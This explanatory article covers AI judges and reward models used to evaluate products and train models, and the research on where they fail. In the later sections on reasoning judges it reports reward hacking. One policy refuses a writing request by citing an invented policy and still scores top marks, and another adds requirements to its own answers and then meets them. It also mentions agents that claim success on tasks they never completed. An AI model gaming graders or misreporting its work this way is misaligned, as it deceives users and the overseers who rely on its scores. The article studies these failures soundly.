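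People still judge the output themselves when it is hard to reduce to text or when their preference is what is being measured. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, including video, 3D design and architecture, and had human evaluators decide whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. To judge whether a client would pay for the work, an evaluator may have to rotate a 3D model or watch a video to the end. *DSArena* (2026) applies the Arena's method to data science. Users compare two complete reports without knowing which agent wrote them, vote, and give their reasons.

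## Checking an AI product before and after release

A company with a customer-service chatbot needs to know whether the latest version still works and whether it makes new mistakes, and a leaderboard is little help with this. Programmers have long used automatic tests for this purpose, running them each time the code changes to catch regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). Most of these tests compare a result with an expected value. A model judge can check things they can't, such as whether a reply to an upset customer was rude.

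### Model graders in developers' tools

OpenAI released Evals, an open-source framework for testing language models, alongside GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it used Evals to find shortcomings and prevent regressions, and that users could track performance across model versions (quoted in TechBriefly, 2023). Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals* lists two groups of templates. Basic templates check whether an answer matches an expected text exactly, partially or approximately. Model-graded templates send the answer to a language model, for example to check its facts against an expert's answer. Users could fill in a template without writing any code.

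Many company chatbots search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search can fail, and so can the answer. *Ragas* (2023) introduced three scores that help to tell these failures apart:

- For faithfulness, a judge splits the answer into short statements and decides whether the passages support each one. The score is the share of statements with support. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reprints the prompts for both steps.
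- For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The score is their average similarity to the real question.
- For context relevance, a judge picks out the sentences needed to answer the question. The score is their share of all the sentences retrieved.

Suppose a shop's chatbot finds the sentence "Returns are free within 30 days with a receipt" and tells a customer that returns are free, that the limit is 30 days and that refunds take a week. The passage supports two of the three statements, so faithfulness, the share of statements it supports, is 0.67. Without the statement about refunds, faithfulness would be 1, but the answer would still be wrong if the shop had since cut the limit to 14 days.

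These scores remain in use. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, replaces context relevance with two scores, one for irrelevant passages and one for missing information.

Developers' platforms now include several kinds of graders. OpenAI's *Graders* describes exact text checks, similarity formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, custom code, and models that return a score. Microsoft also offers a grader that sorts outputs into categories, some of which count as passes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's hosted Evals dashboard and API, and directs users to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

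### From real outputs to narrow judges

A platform supplies the grader, but the team still has to decide what to grade. Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, lists common mistakes: too many metrics, 1-to-5 scales on which nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and ignoring people who know the product's field. A procedure that avoids them runs as follows:

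1. Read a sample of real outputs with someone who knows the subject, and note what is wrong with the bad ones.
2. Group the notes into named failures, such as "invents a refund policy".
3. Write one judge prompt per failure, with a pass or fail verdict. Use ordinary code for anything code can check, such as length.
4. Label a sample by hand, including both good and bad outputs, and set part of it aside while revising the prompt.
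5. Run the judge on the part set aside, and count false alarms and misses separately.
6. Run all the judges on a fixed set of test prompts before each release, and compare the results with the previous version's.
7. After release, run the judges on a sample of live traffic, read what they flag, and add new failures to the tests.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan prefers pass-or-fail verdicts because a correlation does not measure how many bad outputs a judge catches. In one example, GPT-3.5 accepted over 95% of the summaries that agreed with their sources but caught only 30 to 60% of those that didn't.

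OpenAI recommends smooth scores over pass-or-fail verdicts for training, where partial credit shows which changes help the model. A product team, however, usually has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to fix something.

### Criteria that change during grading

People find it hard to say what they want before they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this with EvalGen, a tool they built for writing checks and described in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt, suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a judge prompt. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks.

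Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, most of them on a prompt that extracts well-known names from tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria for errors they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

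Participants could also mean different things by the same words. Given the hashtag #Nike, one participant wanted Nike left out altogether, and another wanted only the # symbol removed. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which matched only what the second participant wanted.

A list of criteria written in advance is therefore a draft. When a team revises it, they need to regrade earlier outputs so that all the labels follow the same standard. A new underlying model can introduce new errors that require further revisions. But a team comparing two releases has to use the same criteria for both, because otherwise a higher pass rate may only mean an easier test. People may also relax a criterion because the model keeps failing it. The change from "every" to "most" could be a sensible correction or a lowered standard, and the study can't show which.

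Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would stop changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs. The researchers did not run longer sessions to test this.

EvalGen's developers also tested its checks on outputs that two of them had graded by hand. Using 16 of those grades per task, EvalGen produced checks that caught 33% of the bad extracts from medical calls and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Current models would probably do better, but even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high for a product that rarely fails.

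### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 messages, and 100 of them contain a particular failure. A judge catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so under 9% of its flags are right. This share is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of messages with the failure, $r$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

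$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows how the same judge does as failures become rarer.

| Failures in 100,000 messages | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

As a team fixes its product's faults, the precision of its judges falls, even if the judges stay the same. Accuracy does not reveal the problem. If 100 of 100,000 messages are failures, the judge is right on 99% of messages, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%.

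A hand-labelled sample with equal numbers of good and bad messages also hides how often the judge's flags will be wrong when failures are rare. On 100 of each, the judge would raise 95 true alarms and about one false one, for a precision of 99%. A sample this small also can't measure a low false-alarm rate. If the judge flags none of 100 good messages, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rate has to be just under 0.1% for half the flags to be right when there are 100 failures. Establishing that takes roughly 3,000 good messages with no false alarms.

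Once a judge is running, a team can measure its precision by reading the flagged messages. Missed failures are much harder to find. In the example, five failures remain among 98,906 unflagged messages, and a random sample of a thousand would probably include none of them.

Judges can miss many failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AI agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. When the strongest judge flagged 10% of the runs, it found only 13% of these false successes, hardly better than the 10% expected by chance. A small classifier trained to detect them found 72%, although half its flags were false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that teams should correct the quality they report for the judge's measured miss rate, much as researchers use a human-labeled sample to correct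 model labels.

### The MagicSchool deployment

MagicSchool sells AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots, and handles millions of messages a month. Its judges had the base-rate problem. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that the judges marked 140,000 of 2.5 million checks as failures over six months. A second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, but staff were clearly spending time on flags that revealed no real problem.

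The company had 21 evaluators, each a judge with instructions for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise, wrong mathematics or a reply cut off in the middle. They run after the fact and help staff decide what to change in the product. A separate system sends teachers real-time alerts about what students write. The team made three changes, in different combinations for different evaluators:

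- Repeated runs. For 16 evaluators, the same judge reads an output up to three, four or five times, and the output fails only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most outputs still need only about one run. Staff can still look up split verdicts, but these do not enter the main queue.
- A choice of judge model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics. One evaluator uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.
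- Softer instructions. Many judges now fail an output only if the fault is unambiguous, runs through the whole response, or shows in the response as a whole and not just in one item on a checklist.

Under the old instructions on praise, for example, a response failed if it had three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also gave useful corrections. Under the new ones, it fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first reading and crowds out the teaching.

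Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic cases. Language models wrote prompts meant to provoke failures in MagicSchool's 12 main products, and Sonnet 4.5 answered them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags from all 21 evaluators | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

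To check that the evaluators still caught serious failures while raising fewer flags, the team built a second set of 570 severe cases, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the writing. Models wrote most of the bad responses, but staff wrote the most dangerous ones because commercial models refused to. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. The evaluators caught between 73.3% and 100% of their severe cases before the changes, and all 21 caught every case afterwards.

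The fall in false alarms is large enough to trust, but the other results are less certain. The severe cases were obvious by design, so catching them all is weak evidence about subtler failures. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Failing an output only when every run fails it makes misses more likely, and nobody measured misses on ordinary cases.

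The precision figures come from different kinds of audit. The team checked the 4,002 earlier flags with fixed rules and some human reading, and the 88 later ones entirely by hand, so some of the rise from 24 to 43 correct flags may come from more careful checking. The paper counts all 20 remaining flags from the evaluator for incomplete answers as false alarms in its main text, but as real failures in a table note. Only the main text fits the total of 43, because 30 of the correct flags were for malformed or cut-off replies and about five were for mathematics. Without the two evaluators for malformed and cut-off replies, 13 of 58 flags (22%) were correct.

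The team also chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse. Precision on real traffic could be lower still, because the team had found that real failures there were too rare to measure. The results also cover only the 21 evaluators that succeeded. The team left out five others, which checked whether a chatbot had followed all its instructions and still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases.

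The study does not separate the effects of the three changes. In an early trial on three evaluators, using three runs instead of one reduced flags by only about 40%, which suggests that a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions mattered most.

### Changes in the judge

One day, the pass rate of MagicSchool's evaluator for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% because the vendor had upgraded the judge model. The product had not become worse, but staff spent time tracing the drop to the upgrade.

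Requesting a fixed version of the judge is only a temporary precaution, because providers retire fixed versions too. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for a preview model. Its grader documentation lists nine fixed versions as judges, and five of them have shutdown dates in 2026. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) adds that providers may update or retire models without notice, and recommends regularly rechecking judges against people.

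Even when a judge model's version is fixed, its verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same answers, with the randomness setting at zero. On the Arena-Hard prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. A team needs to know this rate for its own judge before it attributes a small shift in verdicts to an upgrade.

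Developers often assume that a newer judge will be stricter. To test this, Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026).

| Update | Average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
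| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the last column is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the selection. The update added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond that noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a worse problem than its average suggests. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. It could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge needs a separate check for each task. An update can also change a judge in the expected direction, as with GPT-5.5, which was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4.

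Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before switching judges, using examples of known quality from the product's own field. If most scores are identical, or good and flawed examples get similar scores, the team should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the examples changes more than it would in a repeat run, the team should keep the old judge or rescore everything. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the thresholds need testing elsewhere.

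That audit helps only if the team knows a change is coming. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect unannounced changes. The team keeps a fixed set of old outputs with human labels and has the current judge score a few of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't alter those outputs, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if a team runs it once, but repeating it after every new score makes a false alarm much more likely. In Li's experiments, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by a number that averages 1 as long as the judge stays the same. In that case, the probability that the stake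 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which also set off the alarm for the product, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so a team still has to check the product again after dealing with the judge.

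## Rewarding open-ended answers during training

A judge's errors matter more in training than in product monitoring, because training optimizes the model's answers for the judge's scores. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one odd kind of answer that appears once in 10,000 replies. A product team could tolerate that error. But a model that happens to write such an answer during training gets a high reward for it, writes more like it, and may end up writing little else.

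### Learning a reward from human choices

The standard method took shape in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to train a model to write summaries of Reddit posts that people would prefer, rather than summaries with a high ROUGE score. The researchers trained a reward model on paid labellers' choices between pairs of summaries, then trained the summarising model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. The reward model started as a copy of the summarising model, with an added layer that outputs a single number.

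For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

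$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the summary, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more probable, the logarithm is 6.9, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 takes 0.35 off the reward. The reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data, and the penalty discourages the policy from writing such text.

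People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the length of the summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the trained policies by about 5 points, but people still chose the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time.

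### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how long training against a reward model can continue before it does harm. They needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the scores that the gold-standard model gave their answers.

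The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The shape depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the penalty above over the policy's own answers. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

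where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of 1 and 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20. It has dropped to 1.3 by 64 and is back to its starting value of 0 by about 148. A developer who sees only the proxy score gets no sign that the peak has passed.

In these experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so stopping early would probably have worked as well. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

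Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula describing over-optimisation with a separate reward model also fits the win rates of policies trained by such methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

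### Replacing the human labels

Anthropic was among the first to hand the labelling itself to a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's application of written principles. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
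2. The researchers give it a principle drawn at random from a short list, ask it to criticise its own answer, and then ask it to rewrite the answer. They repeat this with other principles.
3. They train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge reads both, along with a principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the preference label.
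5. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and the human helpfulness labels, then train the policy against it.

Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot about as helpful as one trained on human labels, and less harmful. But with too much training, it began to reply to most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model evidently scored such phrases highly whether or not they suited the conversation.

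Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, which evaluated each pair of responses in both orders to reduce position bias. People then judged the outputs of both policies.

| Result | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
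| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two policies' summaries, they preferred each equally often. The summaries were short and easy for a large model to assess, so the result is weak evidence about answers that are hard for the labelling model to judge.

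In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and judge them. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The best and worst answers were paired to train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), and the improved model repeated the process. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers also more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length, so some of the increase in win rate probably came from longer answers rather than better ones.

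### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

By 2024 developers could choose from dozens of public reward models but had no common way to compare them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) provided a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The difference is usually something people can verify, such as a bug in one of two programs. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The best open model at the time scored 97.3% on reasoning but 76.8% on hard chat, which includes polished answers to the wrong question.

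*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Ties are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring one correct colour over another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best result in the paper was 84.1%, from a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%.

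### Reward models that write before scoring

A conventional reward model outputs its number at once, with no room to check a calculation. A generative reward model writes an assessment first.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, applied this to mathematics. Their model reads a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, writes a step-by-step check $v$, and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over $K$ separately written checks:

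$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x, y, v_k)$$

The model learns by ordinary next-word prediction from written checks that reached the right verdict. To score an answer, it writes several checks and averages the probabilities they end with, so three checks ending with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.6. When the model was used to choose among candidate solutions to grade-school math problems, the percentage of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. This result measures how well the model selects answers and doesn't show how well it works as a reward.

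DeepSeek extended the idea to open-ended questions. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write principles for the question at hand, criticise each answer against them, and then score each answer. During training, the model received a positive reward if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and a negative reward otherwise. Each run produces somewhat different principles, so adding up the scores from many runs gives a finer-grained score than a single run. The model averaged 69.9 across several reward-model benchmarks with one run, 71.0 with 32 runs, and 72.8 when a second model discarded the poor runs.

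Two other projects from 2025 trained judges to reason by reinforcement learning:

- *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, uses pairs in which the better answer is known from the way the researchers made them. For mathematics, one solution is right and the other wrong. For chat, one answer responds to the actual request and the other to an altered version of it. The judge earns a reward for the right choice, with an incentive to make the same choice in both orders. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on RewardBench.
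- *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first imitates the written reasoning of stronger models, then earns a reward for each right choice. It solves a reasoning problem itself before judging the answers, and for a chat request it writes its own criteria.

General-purpose models have largely caught up with these judges. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The better of two RM-R1 models with 32 billion parameters chose the preferred answer 75.1% of the time, compared with 74.1% for Qwen3-14B without special training and 78.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

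### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

A judge's good score on a fixed test does not show what happens when a policy trains against that judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used the same design as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and took gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold-standard judge.

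1. The gold judge scored chatbot answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Ordinary judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(\hat s-s)^2/81$ for a score $\hat s$ when the gold score was $s$. A score that was 3 points off therefore earned 0.89.
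3. They trained three small chatbots against these judges, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. Along the way, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with ordinary judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but no judge size prevented the collapse. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

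In training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the higher scores did not reflect better answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The model being trained, Llama 3.1 8B, refused, claiming that platform policy forbids writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. In its reasoning, the gold judge accepted the policy as real, and it gave the answer a 9.

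The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so answers the researchers inspected. The judge's prompt already had markers around the answer and an instruction to give very low scores to text designed to win high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target the strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs for the second version of Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. This policy wrote extra requirements into its answers and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements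 as the user's own.

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges to see what made the difference. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also works for numerical scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, ordinary | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, ordinary, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapse |
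| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

A training judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome of training, but imitating the gold judge's reasoning made a large difference. A likely explanation is that the training judge also learns the gold judge's errors. When a policy exploits an error that both judges make, its gold score rises with its reward, instead of falling as it does when only the training judge makes the error. If so, the policies with high gold scores were also reward hacking, and the gold judge could not detect it.

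The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends on the starting model. Both deceived judges date from 2025, and stronger judges might catch these tricks. Even so, a second model judge is not enough to check a policy, and someone also has to read its answers.

### Accuracy on a test and usefulness in training

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a smaller test that predicts the result. RewardBench 2 predicts performance well for one use of reward models, picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores.

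The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. In trials with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, including some of the top scorers, did much worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with those models.

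Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a similarly weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's real improvement. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their explanation is that some errors matter much more than others. In a simplified model of training, the push towards an answer $y$ is

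$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is how often the policy already writes it and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent one (0.8) 30% of the time, and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 towards the excellent answer and 0.37 towards the decent one. The policy settles on the decent answer and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the decent answer −1 removes that trap, so its error helps. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes make little difference. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore some errors that are probably harmless. It usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

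A less accurate judge can be more useful for training because it produces fewer ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges give medical and scientific answers either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested, but training on them produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. The training method compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward, which happened less often with ratings.

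A reward model's accuracy predicts training results in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026), which trains models to score videos of robots at work, reports a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy and the robot's performance after training.

A judge's written reasons may be more informative than its verdicts. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, after finding that their accuracy was within a point on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The researchers found that RRM-32B often made the right choice for a bad reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro, which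 also wrote the reference explanations, rejected the reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used in training, accuracy correlated with the policy's results at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of choices that were both correct and well reasoned correlated with them at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison covers only a handful of models, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which is too little variation for accuracy to predict much.

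Lai and colleagues also trained a judge that earned a reward only when both its choice and its reasons were right. Training with this judge raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7, while a judge rewarded for the choice alone raised it to 59.4. But the whole improvement came from three conversation tests that model judges grade, including a rise from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard. Scores on all five tests with checkable answers fell slightly. Liu and colleagues' policies scored even higher on Arena-Hard with deceptive answers, so people would need to read this policy's answers to know how much better they are.

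## Checking answers when training reasoning models

A policy can exploit a reward model because the reward model only estimates which answers people would prefer. Some tasks can be graded without such an estimate. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, a short program can check whether the policy wrote 42, and adding bullet points or flattery won't change the result.

This kind of check suits reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing the final answer with a known one is much easier than grading thousands of words of reasoning. Training can then reinforce whatever reasoning tends to lead to correct answers, without anyone having to define good reasoning.

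### Verifiable rewards

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), in which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI describe how they trained a family of open models. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. Other groups had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. The Tulu team used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were requests with a condition that a program can test, such as a minimum length.

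Training on each kind of prompt raised scores on the matching test. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results worse. Over-optimisation still occurred. Policies that drifted further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all the tests.

### Reward design in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with just two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer. For code, it ran the answer against test cases. During training, the share of problems from the mathematics competition AIME 2024 that R1-Zero solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

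The researchers say they did not use reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

Language models still did some of the judging for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users:

- An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases for coding problems. The researchers discarded tests that correct solutions failed, and selected ones that caught faulty solutions.
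- When the researchers collected about 600,000 worked solutions as training examples, DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the answers with references.
- For general requests, a reward model scored helpfulness. It had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each, with the answers in random order. Another reward model scored safety.

The researchers used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last training stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward rose while the policy's results on programming problems fell.

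That last stage raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3 and barely changed its mathematics scores. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs with Arena-Hard's own judging prompt, so the model had in effect trained for that style of judgment. Some of the gain may therefore not carry over to human readers.

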